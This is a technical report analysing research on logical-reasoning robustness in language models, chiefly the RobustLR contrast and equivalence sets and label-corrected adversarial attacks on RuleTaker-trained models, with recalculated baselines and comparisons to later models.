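Their example uses the theory about Sarah, which also contains the fact "Mark is smart" and the rules "If Mark is smart then John is tall" and "Tall people are nice", so "John is nice" is True. They say that "John is nice" no longer follows if an attacker changes "Mark is smart" to "Mark is intelligent". This is correct if the word changes in the rule, because no other sentence makes Mark intelligent. If it changes in the fact, "John is nice" still follows. The theory gives no way to derive that Mark is happy, so "Anyone who is not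 happy is smart" makes him smart, and John is still tall and nice. (The second case was worked out for this report.) The effect of an edit is easy to misjudge by eye, even in a theory of eight sentences.

Gaskell and colleagues therefore make each edit twice, once in the English and once in the logic program from which the English was generated. The solver ProbLog then computes a new label from the edited program. They applied this correction to two existing word-level attacks, HotFlip and TextFooler, on a RoBERTa model trained on RuleTaker:

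| Attack | Apparent success rate (%) | Success rate with recomputed labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 81 | 22 |
| TextFooler | 84 | 10 |

Most of the apparent success came from edits that changed the correct answer. The model changed its answer too, and the uncorrected score counted this as a failure.

The lower figures depend on their own strict convention, under which the solver treats "smart" and "intelligent" as unrelated properties. A person who knows that the two words mean the same would still conclude that John is nice. The convention suits a task in which the theory is supposed to be the only source of information, but it makes some of the recomputed labels differ from what an ordinary reader would say.

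A solver can also produce wrong labels if the theory is inconsistent. No situation satisfies contradictory premises, so in classical logic every statement follows from them. *Prove What You Can* (2026) examines a system that translates English premises into formulas and revises answers with a prover. It reports that 52 of the system's 378 revised answers were wrong, and 41 of those came from contradictory formulas. All 41 became True because the system tried to prove each statement before trying its negation. Another 28 revised answers came from contradictory formulas and were right only because the correct answer happened to be True. Many of the contradictions came from translation, for example from reading "either … or" as allowing both. Gaskell and colleagues avoid translation errors by editing the original logic program. An edit can still introduce a contradiction, so a classical solver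 should check that the theory is consistent before it assigns a label.

### Rewrites that depend on the other facts

In classical logic, a rule and its contrapositive are equivalent, so replacing any number of rules in any theory with their contrapositives doesn't change what the theory entails.

LAVA, the trained attacker that Gaskell and colleagues built, uses a weaker kind of equivalence. It may replace a fact a with the rule "if b then a", provided b is another fact in the theory. For example, if the theory states that Charlie is tall and that Gary is smart, the first fact can become "If Gary is smart then Charlie is tall". This rule alone is weaker than the fact it replaced, but combined with the fact that Gary is smart, it still implies that Charlie is tall under all three readings of "not".

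Replacing a fact with a rule that derives it is safe only as long as the facts the rule depends on remain derivable. Suppose an editor replaces the fact a with "if b then a" and the fact b with "if a then b". Either replacement would be safe on its own, but after both, neither a nor b can be derived.

Deletions cause the same problem. One of LAVA's successful attacks starts from a theory stating that Dave is big. The attacker replaced this fact with "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big" and deleted the facts that Fiona is round and that Charlie is furry. The correct answer to "Dave is big" became False, but the RoBERTa model answered True. Gaskell and colleagues could count this as an error because they ran the solver on the fully edited theory. In under 2% of cases, the edits created a cycle through negation and the solver could not return a label. They recorded those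 attacks as unsuccessful.

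## Adding "and", "or" and "not" to a rule: the RobustLR contrast sets

RobustLR's contrast sets test whether a model that can use a rule still uses it correctly after "and", "or" or "not" is added to it. Sanyal and colleagues built one set for each operator and tested models they had trained on 50,000 problems. The models solved nearly all the held-out problems from the same generator as the training data, but scored far lower on the edited ones.

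### Building an edit

Each edit starts from a base theory and a statement that the theory proves or refutes. A program then takes up to four steps:

1. It chooses a rule from the proof set, so that the edit affects the derivation of the statement.
2. It joins a new condition t to the rule's existing condition p, using "and" or "or". The base theory neither states t nor implies it.
3. In some versions, it adds t or "not t" to the theory as a fact.
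4. In some versions, it negates the rule's conclusion q.

For the "not" set, the program adds no new condition. It negates the rule's condition, its conclusion, or both.

The table gives the correct answer to the statement q. The base theory contains the fact p and the rule p → q, so the base answer is True.

| Edited rule | Fact: p | Facts: p, t | "Not t" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and t → q | Unknown | True | Unknown |
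| p and t → not q | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| p or t → q | True | True | Unknown* |
| p or t → not q | False | False | Unknown* |
| p → not q | False | | |
| not p → q | Unknown | | |
| not p → not q | Unknown | | |

\* In these two versions the program also replaces the fact p with "not p", because p alone would satisfy the "or".

Three of these edits look like this in the theory about Charlie and Erin, where p is "Charlie is tall", t is "Charlie is round" and q is "Erin is kind":

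- **"And" with "not t".** Charlie is tall, Charlie is not round, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall and round. The rule does not apply, but it doesn't make Erin unkind either, so the answer is Unknown.
- **"Or" with a negated conclusion.** Charlie is tall, and Erin is not kind if Charlie is tall or round. Being tall is enough for the rule to apply, so "Erin is kind" is False.
- **A negated condition.** Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is not tall. The rule again does not apply, and the answer is Unknown. Anyone who reads "if" as "only if" will wrongly answer False.

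When the base answer is False, the edits mirror these, with True and False swapped. The labels assume that the statement is the edited rule's conclusion. If the rule came earlier in a chain, negating its conclusion would usually break the chain and leave the final statement Unknown.

In theories this small, classical entailment and forward chaining over explicit negations give the same answer in every row (checked for this report). These edits therefore do not penalize a model that has learned forward chaining, whereas contrapositives do.

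### The training problems

Sanyal and colleagues generated four training sets, each with 50,000 problems for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for the in-distribution test:

- NOT has negation but only simple rules, with one condition and one conclusion.
- AND+NOT also has rules with "and".
- OR+NOT has rules with "or" instead.
- All has all three operators.

RobustLR has no set without negation, because such a set could contain no False answers. None of the sets has "or" in a conclusion, because a rule concluding "Erin is kind or Gary is round" would not determine which of the two was true. The sentences describe people's simple properties ("Alex is green") or family relationships ("Mary is the daughter of Gary"). Each of the three contrast sets has 20,000 items.

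The generator adapts a method from Zhang and colleagues, who fixed the answers first and then chose rules to fit them. In the published algorithm it works as follows:

1. It draws 10 to 30 basic sentences, negates some of them, and arranges them all in layers.
2. It marks each sentence as provable or unprovable.
3. For each sentence above the first layer, it writes a rule with that sentence as the conclusion. The condition consists of one or two sentences from the layer below that carry the same mark, joined by "and" or "or" if there are two.
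4. It states the provable sentences of the first layer as facts.
5. It picks a statement. An unprovable one gets the label Unknown. A provable one gets True, or False if the generator negates it first.

Sanyal and colleagues also wanted to remove shortcuts such as the number of rules. They kept the numbers of True, False and Unknown statements similar within each theory, discarding theories where the labels were too uneven. Their plots show no significant link between the label and simple counts of facts, rules or operators.

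This balancing leaves another gap, which the paper does not discuss. Both parts of a compound condition carry the same mark, so either both are provable or neither is. "Charlie is tall and round" and "Charlie is tall or round" therefore always have the same effect, and no training problem shows how the two words differ. The original method did not have this restriction. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, B is a fact, A is unprovable, and the rule is "A and B → D". A model must not conclude D from B alone, which is also what RobustLR's "and" edits require.

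A similar gap affects "not". The generator negates a sentence before it writes the rules, and it then uses the sentence in that form everywhere in the theory. If it draws each basic sentence only once, a theory with the fact "Charlie is tall" never contains a rule that begins "If Charlie is not tall". The model needs "not" to compare the statement with what the theory proves, but it can ignore the word when it matches facts to conditions. (Both gaps were inferred for this report from the published algorithm, and the code that produced the data may differ from it.)

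### Scores on the edited problems

The table shows results after training on All, except for GPT-3, which received no such training. The contrast scores are weighted F1 and include the unedited base problem.

| Model | Held-out problems | "And" set | "Or" set | "Not" set | Contrast average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| T5-Large | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
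| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3, examples in prompt | | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Humans | | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Of the four trained models, RoBERTa-Large and T5-Large had the best held-out scores but the lowest averages on the contrast sets. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the logical operators robustly and probably relied on spurious patterns.

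For context, we calculated the scores of three artificial policies from the table of edits and the weighted F1 formula, assuming that every family is complete.

| Policy | "And" set | "Or" set | "Not" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the correct base answer after every edit | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Always answer Unknown | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Apply a rule if any part of its condition matches a fact, ignoring "not" in the match | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

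All the trained models did much better than the first policy, so they did respond to the edits. RoBERTa-Large scored 0.44 on the "and" set, hardly better than always answering Unknown. It did not follow that policy, though, since it answered the base problems almost perfectly.

The third policy would solve every problem from the published generator, where one matching part guarantees that the whole condition holds. On the contrast sets, it would score almost the same as RoBERTa-Large and T5-Large for "or" and slightly lower for "not". Both models did better than the policy on "and", so they must have given "and" some of its proper meaning. A model could therefore learn the training task perfectly and still get contrast scores as low as these, although similar scores don't prove that a model follows the policy.

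Sanyal and colleagues call for better inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies that lead a model to prefer some solutions over others. But if no training example distinguishes "and" from "or", more varied data might be enough to raise the low scores. The test also does not meet Geiger and colleagues' fairness condition, because All lacks the combinations of facts that distinguish the two operators.

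### The human baseline and GPT-3

Three computer science graduate students answered 30 randomly chosen problems from each set, deciding whether the theory entailed the statement, contradicted it or left it open. The students agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and their average score was 27 points above T5-11B's.

That gap is too large to be chance. Sanyal and colleagues also note that people, like the models, found "not" hardest, then "and", then "or". But with 30 problems per set, each score has a standard error of roughly 4 to 7 points (calculated here by treating the scores as accuracies), so the order of the human scores could easily be chance. The students also knew what "and" and "or" meant before they began. Their scores confirm that most of the problems have a clear answer, but they are weak evidence of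 what a learner could work out from the training data alone.

Sanyal and colleagues tested GPT-3, the general-purpose model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, under different conditions. It answered 500 problems from each set with three solved examples in the prompt, and using ten examples gave nearly the same result. They attribute its low score to the difference between its training text and their synthetic problems. The prompt may also have contributed, because it ended with "Yes or no?" even though "Maybe" was also allowed and was the correct answer to more than half of the "and" problems.

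Later models do much better. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) tested models from 2024 on 240 RobustLR problems drawn from both the contrast and equivalence sets. The models had to write out their reasoning, and an answer counted as correct only if every step of its proof was valid. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 62.1% of the problems, GPT-4o on 79.6% and Llama-3.3 70B on 80.0%. GPT-4o's score rose to 97.9% when a search program had it apply one rule at a time and stored each new fact. These percentages use a different measure from the 2022 F1 scores.

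More recent models can still change their answers to individual problems while their average accuracy stays about the same, as in the tests by Thatikonda and colleagues. On one dataset of first-order logic problems, Gemma3-27B scored 81.2% before any operator edits and 82.1% after up to two edits that left the correct answer unchanged.

### Matching the training to the test

Training on an operator usually helped with edits that used it. RoBERTa-Large and T5-3B show how far this went:

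| Training set | RoBERTa-Large: "and" | "or" | "not" | T5-3B: "and" | "or" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AND+NOT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| OR+NOT | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

RoBERTa-Large did best on "and" edits after training on AND+NOT, and both models did best on "or" edits after training that included "or". But T5-3B scored 0.58 on "and" edits whether or not its training had included "and", and training on "or" alone lowered that score to 0.44. This drop would be expected if the model had learned from "or" rules that one satisfied condition is enough and applied this to "and" rules too.

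Training on all three operators gave no general advantage. RoBERTa-Large averaged 0.47 after training on All and 0.52 after training on AND+NOT. In this comparison, every training set included "not", but no score on the "not" set exceeded 0.60.

### Pretraining, data, size and distractors

Pretraining mattered more than the choice of training set. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network with RoBERTa-Large's architecture from scratch on All, with no earlier exposure to English. It averaged 0.14, against 0.47 for the pretrained version. Its scores on the three sets (0.10, 0.21 and 0.10) equal or fall slightly below those of the policy that ignores the edits. Ordinary text gives a model evidence about "and" and "or" that the synthetic problems do not, which may explain why the pretrained models did better than their fine-tuning data alone would suggest.

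RoBERTa-Large's performance rose with the number of training examples of the same kind and then levelled off. If the gap in the generator is part of the cause, the plateau is unsurprising, since additional problems would have the same gap.

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank. The average score rose from 0.46 for T5-Large, which has under a billion parameters, to 0.58 with 3 billion and 0.61 with 11 billion. The largest model trained for only two passes through the data, so a model of that size might score higher with more training. It still scored far below the human baseline.

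Distractors, the facts and rules outside the proof set, made the edited problems somewhat harder. In the final version of Sanyal and colleagues' paper, removing them generally improved the scores or left them about the same. In an earlier version, which used differently sampled data, RoBERTa-Large trained on all three operators scored 0.83 on "and" edits without distractors and 0.74 with them. For "or" edits, the scores were 0.60 and 0.55. Finding the relevant sentences is therefore part of the difficulty, but it can't account for most of the errors on "or".

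### Scores by type of edit

To compare the operators, Sanyal and colleagues divided the edits into groups. "And only" and "or only" contain the edits that add no negation. The groups "and with not" and "or with not" contain those with a negated fact, a negated conclusion or both. The scores after training on All were:

| Group | RoBERTa-Large | T5-Large | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base problem ("and" set) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
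| "And" only | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| "And" with "not" | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| "Or" only | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| "Or" with "not" | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| "Not" only | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The base scores show that the models could solve the problems before the edits, so the losses come from the edits themselves.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that negation is the hardest operator. Every model scores lowest on "not" among the three single-operator groups. Adding negation to another operator also lowers every score, by 5 to 10 points for "and" and by 13 to 36 points for "or".

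Sanyal and colleagues rank "and" as the second hardest operator and suggest this is because every part of the condition has to hold. The earlier version of their paper makes this ranking doubtful. In that version, they reported that "or" was harder than "and", and RoBERTa-Large came close to the human score on "and" edits without distractors (0.83 against 0.89). The group scores explain much of the reversal. In the earlier data, the model handled the two operators about equally well without negation (0.84 for "and", 0.87 for "or"), and the low result for "or" came from the edits that also used "not". In the final data, the model still scored 0.81 on "or" alone, but its score on "and" alone had fallen to 0.41.

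Both versions of the paper print the same sampling algorithm, so in both cases the training problems would not have determined how "and" differs from "or". A model's treatment of "and" could then depend on incidental features of the sample, and the ranking of the two operators would not be a stable property of the models.

The finding about negation is more consistent. In both versions, adding "not" to an "and" edit or an "or" edit lowered the score of every model trained on all three operators. But the groups with negation also contain a larger share of problems whose correct answer is Unknown, so the lower scores may be due more to that answer than to the word "not".

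## Whether the models misread negation or fail to answer Unknown

RobustLR's edits with negation tend to have Unknown as the correct answer more often than those without it. The answer is Unknown for none of the "or only" edits and half of the "and only" edits, compared with half of the "or with not" edits, two thirds of the "not only" edits and three quarters of the "and with not" edits. A model that never answered Unknown would therefore do badly on most of the negation groups even if it handled "not" perfectly.

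The group scores generally fall as the share of Unknown answers rises. T5-Large's scores fall steadily, from 0.84 with no Unknown answers to 0.24 where they make up three quarters. T5-3B's scores fall in the same order and level off at 0.49. RoBERTa-Large breaks this order once, scoring slightly lower on "not only" (0.26) than on "and with not" (0.34).

The "and only" and "or with not" groups have the same share of Unknown answers, but every "or with not" edit adds a "not" and no "and only" edit does. If "not" were the main obstacle, the "or with not" group should be harder, but all three models scored 8 to 14 points higher on it. The comparison is imperfect because the groups also differ in their main operator. Still, it counts against Sanyal and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the same scores, that negation is the hardest operator.

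### Scores by label

An appendix to their paper breaks the results down by correct answer. After training on All, the scores were:

| Model | Contrast set | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | "And" | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| | "Or" | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| | "Not" | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| T5-Large | "And" | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| | "Or" | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| | "Not" | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
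| T5-3B | "And" | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| | "Or" | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| | "Not" | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The appendix does not give the metric, so the figures are read here as the share of items with each label that the model got right. They can't be ordinary F1 scores for each label, because half the items in the "not" set are Unknown and T5-Large answered True or False to most of them. Those answers would count as false positives, so the F1 scores for True and False could not both exceed 0.7 (own calculation).

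On this reading, the models solved most of the edited problems that had a definite answer and failed most of those whose answer was Unknown. The gap is as wide in the "and" set as in the "not" set. Sanyal and colleagues say in the appendix that Unknown is "relatively harder than the other two labels" and that the largest of the three models handles it best.

About a third of the held-out problems have the answer Unknown, and RoBERTa-Large and T5-Large got nearly all of them right, so a general bias against Unknown doesn't fully explain their errors on the edited problems. In the published generator, a statement is Unknown only when no part of the relevant condition is provable. In the edited problems, part of the condition often holds, or the theory contains the same words with a "not" added or removed, and the models failed when this made a rule look as if it applied.

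The scores for each label also explain some of the differences between training sets. RoBERTa-Large did better on the contrast sets after training on AND+NOT than after training on All, and the gain came from Unknown items, where its scores rose to between 0.38 and 0.49. Its scores on True and False items fell in every set except the "and" set, where they barely changed. When T5-3B's training included "or" but not "and", it scored 0.30 on Unknown items in the "and" set, compared with 0.53 after training on NOT. It still got 95% of the True and False items right, so the lower overall score came from applying rules whose conditions were only partly met.

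RoBERTa-Large has one weakness with "not" that is unrelated to Unknown answers. Each family in the "not" set has two items with a definite answer, the base problem and the version with a negated conclusion. The model got all the base problems right but only 76% of the two kinds together, which implies about 52% on the negated conclusions. The same calculation gives 82% for T5-Large and 95% for T5-3B. These three estimates are not in the paper and assume complete families. The weakness is therefore limited to RoBERTa-Large and, to a lesser extent, T5-Large.

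### A reasoner that ignores "not" and "and"

A very simple artificial policy, scored earlier on whole contrast sets, makes nearly the same errors as the trained models. It applies a rule if any part of the rule's condition matches a fact, ignoring any "not" in the condition. It does take account of whether the conclusion is negated, so it can answer False. Its scores for each group of edits allow a closer comparison.

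Suppose the rule in the theory about Charlie and Erin becomes "Erin is kind, if Charlie is not tall". One of the facts is that Charlie is tall, so the toy reasoner applies the rule and answers True, although the correct answer is Unknown.

The calculations below are for families whose base answer is True. When the base answer is False, True and False swap places and the scores are the same. Each reasoner has a nonzero F1 for only one label, so its score is that F1 multiplied by the label's weight.

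| Group | Correct answers | Toy reasoner's answers | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" only | Unknown, True | True, True | 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.33 |
| "And" with "not" | Unknown, Unknown, False, Unknown | True, False, False, False | 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.13 |
| "Or" only | True, True | True, True | 1 × 1 = 1.00 |
| "Or" with "not" | Unknown, False, False, Unknown | True, False, False, False | 1/2 × 4/5 = 0.40 |
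| "Not" only | False, Unknown, Unknown | False, True, False | 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22 |

My calculation assumes that Sanyal and colleagues scored each group one theory at a time, as they did the whole sets. If they instead pooled all the theories before scoring, and True and False base answers were equally common, the toy reasoner's five scores would be 0.33, 0.10, 1.00, 0.33 and 0.17.

The next table compares it with the trained models and with a policy of always answering Unknown.

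| Group | Toy reasoner | T5-Large | RoBERTa-Large | T5-3B | Always Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" only | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| "And" with "not" | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| "Or" only | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| "Or" with "not" | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| "Not" only | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

T5-Large comes closest to the toy reasoner, with an average difference of 0.09. RoBERTa-Large differs by 0.12 and T5-3B by 0.26. T5-Large's scores by label also fit the toy reasoner, which would get every True and False item right and every Unknown item wrong.

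The toy reasoner matches the models poorly in two places. All three models lost points on the "or only" edits, where applying the rule always gives the right answer, so they must make some other kind of error too. They also did better than the toy reasoner on "and with not", so they sometimes detected an unmet condition. T5-3B did this often enough that the toy reasoner is a bad description of it. Even T5-Large's close match is only suggestive without its answers to individual problems, because very different procedures can produce similar averages.

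Always answering Unknown scores higher than all three models on "not only" and "and with not", the two groups with the lowest scores. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) warns that, in tests with unanswerable questions, this strategy inflates the score without any reasoning. In RobustLR, a model could score well above T5-3B on the "and with not" edits by answering Unknown more often, without learning anything about "not".

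### Retraining without the Unknown label

Sanyal and colleagues ran a control study to measure how much the results depend on the Unknown label. They removed every Unknown problem from the All training set, retrained RoBERTa-Large on the rest, and removed the Unknown items from the test sets. The table gives the weighted F1 before and after these removals, and the score for repeating the correct base answer after every edit (own calculation).

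| Contrast set | RoBERTa-Large, three labels | RoBERTa-Large, two labels | Repeat base answer, three labels | Repeat base answer, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| "Or" | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| "Not" | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

Removing a label moves RoBERTa-Large's score on the "not" set from the lowest of the operator sets to the highest, and its score on the "or" set from the highest to the lowest. If the model's main problem had been the word "not", the "not" set should not have become the easiest.

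However, the rise from 0.47 to 0.83 overstates the improvement. With two labels, even a policy that ignores the edits gains 28 points. The scores by label also show that RoBERTa-Large was already good at the remaining True and False items before retraining. On the "or" set, it seems to have become worse. It got about 92% of the True and False items right before retraining, and its weighted F1 of 0.77 afterwards corresponds to an accuracy of between 77% and 83% on the same kinds of item (own calculation).

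The model did do better on negated conclusions. In the reduced "not" set, each family has only a base problem and a version with its conclusion negated. A family scores 1 if the model gets both right and 1/3 if it gets only the base right. If the model always got the base right, an average of 0.90 means it got about 85% of the negated conclusions right, compared with about 52% when it had three labels. Many of its earlier errors on these items may therefore have been Unknown answers, though the published scores do not show which wrong answer it gave.

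The study does not test negated conditions. Every edit that puts "not" into a condition has the answer Unknown, so the filter removed all of them. In every remaining item, the edited rule's condition holds in full. The "not" set in the control study is therefore much narrower than its name suggests.

### The claim that no statistical cue remained

Sanyal and colleagues designed the control study for a different purpose, to test whether shortcuts like the number of rules, which Zhang and colleagues had identified, fully explain such failures. In the two-label training set, every theory had exactly as many True statements as False ones, so Sanyal and colleagues concluded that the model could not learn any statistic of the data. Since the model still scored about 15 points below its in-distribution score, they inferred that spurious cues were not the only cause of failure.

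If the balancing makes True and False equally common within each theory, nothing about the theory alone can help predict the answer. The number of rules, the number of facts, the average length of a condition and any combination of them are all uninformative. Zhang and colleagues could not achieve this, because their problems had no negation and so no statements that a theory refutes.

It does not rule out cues that depend on the theory and the statement together. One such cue solves the whole two-label training set. The model finds the fact or rule whose conclusion concerns the same person and property as the statement, then answers True if the conclusion and the statement both contain "not" or both lack it, and False otherwise. Given the rule "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall", it would answer True to "Erin is kind" and False to "Erin is not kind" without checking whether Charlie is tall.

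This works because the filter leaves only statements that the theory proves or refutes, and the published generator uses each sentence with the same sign throughout a theory. Judging from the published algorithm, a model therefore never has to check a condition and can ignore "and" and "or". A model might also be able to guess the answer from the statement alone, because a "not" in the statement makes one answer more likely than the other unless the generator negates half of its basic sentences.

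However, sign matching does not explain RoBERTa-Large's remaining errors. All the edits left in the test have a satisfied condition, so the sign of the edited rule's conclusion still gives the right answer whenever the statement is that conclusion. A model that used only sign matching would score 1.00 on all three sets, but RoBERTa-Large scored between 0.77 and 0.90.

So the study supports part of the researchers' conclusion, that something other than the number of rules and facts was making the model fail. But neither the training problems nor the remaining edits require a model to understand "and" or "or", so the errors can't show that it had failed to learn those operators. The unfamiliar form of the theories could just as easily have caused them.

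### Conditions that contain "not"

The original three-label test can't show whether models misread negated conditions or fail to answer Unknown, because no edit in RobustLR combines a negated condition with a True or False answer. A model that ignores "not" in a condition makes the same mistakes as one that fails to answer Unknown when a rule is present, so breaking down the results by label can't distinguish them.

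The best evidence that negation is difficult in its own right comes from the earlier version of Sanyal and colleagues' paper. After training on all three operators, RoBERTa-Large got 94% of the Unknown items right in the "and" set but only 45% in the "or" set, both without distractors. The label can't account for the difference, since it was the same in both cases. In the "or" set, an answer is Unknown only if the facts deny both parts of the condition, as when Charlie is neither tall nor round. But half of the Unknown items in the "and" set also contain a denied part, and the model must have got at least 88% of those right to reach 94% overall. It therefore took account of "not" in at least some items, and its trouble may have been with "or" and "not" in combination.

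A cleaner test would need no Unknown answers. Take these two rules:

- Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall.
- Erin is not kind, if Charlie is not tall.

If the only fact is "Charlie is tall", then "Erin is kind" is True. If the fact changes to "Charlie is not tall", the statement becomes False. A reasoner that ignores "not" in conditions would apply both rules in both versions and reach a contradiction each time. Reluctance to answer Unknown would make no difference. (This pair was devised for this report and is not in RobustLR.)

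Research on ordinary sentence pairs has found models that behave as if "not" were absent. *ScoNe* (2023) tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, using sets of six examples with zero, one or two negations, only some of which affect the part of the sentence that decides the answer. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, was right 97% to 99% of the time when no negation affected that part, and 89% of the time when two did and cancelled each other out. When exactly one did, its accuracy fell to 69%, or to 48% if the sentence also contained an irrelevant negation. A model that ignores negation would show much the same pattern.

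Models of RoBERTa's generation can learn the distinction if their training includes it. DeBERTa-v3-base, a similar model, failed systematically on *ScoNe* after training on existing datasets, including some that focus on negation, but was nearly perfect after training on problems like those in the test. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) likewise reports accuracies above 99% on several parts of *ScoNe* for such models trained on the *ScoNe* training data.

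Those results come from systematic edits of existing sentence pairs, and questions about whole passages are harder. CondaQA groups questions about passages with negation so that small edits to a passage can change the answer. Tan and Blanco list earlier results in which a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large answered 54.1% of the questions correctly but got every version right in only 13.6% of the groups. Training of this kind therefore teaches a model to handle "not" in a narrow set of sentences, and RobustLR's templates would require no more than that.

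### Default answers in current models

Among current models, the strongest have no comparable weakness on any label, while others tend to answer Unknown too often, the opposite of the 2022 models' error. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, generated 2,880 rule problems, a third for each label, with up to 20 steps of reasoning. The share of each label that three models got right was:

| Model | True (%) | False (%) | Unknown (%) |
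|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 |

Without its reasoning mode, GPT-5.4 answered Unknown to 87.7% of the problems whose correct answer was False. Zheng and colleagues explain that models tend to reason forward from the premises and often answer Unknown when they reach neither the statement nor a contradiction.

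Their test has its own confound, though. By construction, the True statements are general rules ("For every food item, if …"), and the False ones are negations of such rules, for example that some animal builds nests, has webbed feet and has no stripes. The low score on False problems may therefore reflect the statement's form as much as its label.

More reasoning can increase unwarranted Unknown answers. In Gu and Chen's test, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's consistency on nested negations from 50% to 94%. But on questions about "all" and "some", the same setting led it to answer "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, always wrongly, compared with 5 times without reasoning. A single score combining the two kinds of question would have hidden both changes.

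## Rewriting rules as contrapositives and merging them

On RobustLR's other three test sets, the edit changes how the rules are written but not the correct answer. Sanyal and colleagues report scores mostly between 0.72 and 0.98 on these equivalence sets, much higher than on the contrast sets. But the scoring is lenient, since a model that solves every base problem and fails every rewritten one still gets 0.67.

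### The three rewrites

| Rewrite | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | p → q becomes not q → not p | Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall. | If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall. |
| Merging two rules with the same condition | p → q and p → r become p → (q and r) | Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall. Gary is round, if Charlie is tall. | Erin is kind and Gary is round, if Charlie is tall. |
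| Merging two rules with the same conclusion | p → q and r → q become (p or r) → q | Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall. Erin is kind, if Gary is round. | Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall or Gary is round. |

Sanyal and colleagues call the two merges "Distributive 1" and "Distributive 2". A merge changes one pair of rules, while contraposition replaces every rule in the theory, including the distractors. None of the three rewrites changes the facts or the statement. All three preserve the answer in classical logic, but contraposition can change it in closed-world data.

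The definitions also allow p, q and r to be compound. The contrapositive of "If Charlie is tall or round, then Erin is kind" is "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall and not round". If the rule instead requires Charlie to be tall *and* round, the contrapositive ends "then Charlie is not tall or not round". Sanyal and colleagues kept "or" out of conclusions in their training data, so the contrapositive of a rule with "and" in its condition would have a form the models had not been trained on.

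### Scores by model and training set

The table gives the weighted F1 for each model and training set.

| Training set | Rewrite | RoBERTa-Large | T5-Large | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | Contrapositive | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| | Same condition | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| | Same conclusion | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.54* |
| AND+NOT | Contrapositive | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| | Same condition | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
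| | Same conclusion | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| OR+NOT | Contrapositive | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | Same condition | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| | Same conclusion | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| All | Contrapositive | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| | Same condition | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| | Same conclusion | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

\* This figure is doubtful. Sanyal and colleagues also report the same model's scores by correct answer, which are 0.95 on False items and 0.96 on True ones. Since the set has no other items, the overall score should be about 0.95.

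Contrapositives were the hardest of the three rewrites for nearly every model, and the choice of training set made little difference to scores on them. After training on All, T5-11B scored 0.76 on contrapositives, 0.76 on the same-condition merges and 0.97 on the same-conclusion merges. The three graduate students who provided the human baseline scored 0.81, 0.97 and 0.96. GPT-3 scored 0.36, 0.78 and 0.87.

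### The two-thirds floor

Each family in these sets has a base problem and a rewritten one with the same correct answer. If that answer is True and the model gets only the base problem right, it has one true positive, no false positives and one false negative for the label True, so its F1 for that label is 2/(2 + 0 + 1), or 2/3. True is the only correct label in the family, so the family's score is also 2/3. A family scores 1 if the model gets both problems right and 0 if it gets neither right.

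If a model solves every base problem and a share w of the rewritten ones, then:

- Score = 2/3 + w/3
- w = 3 × score − 2

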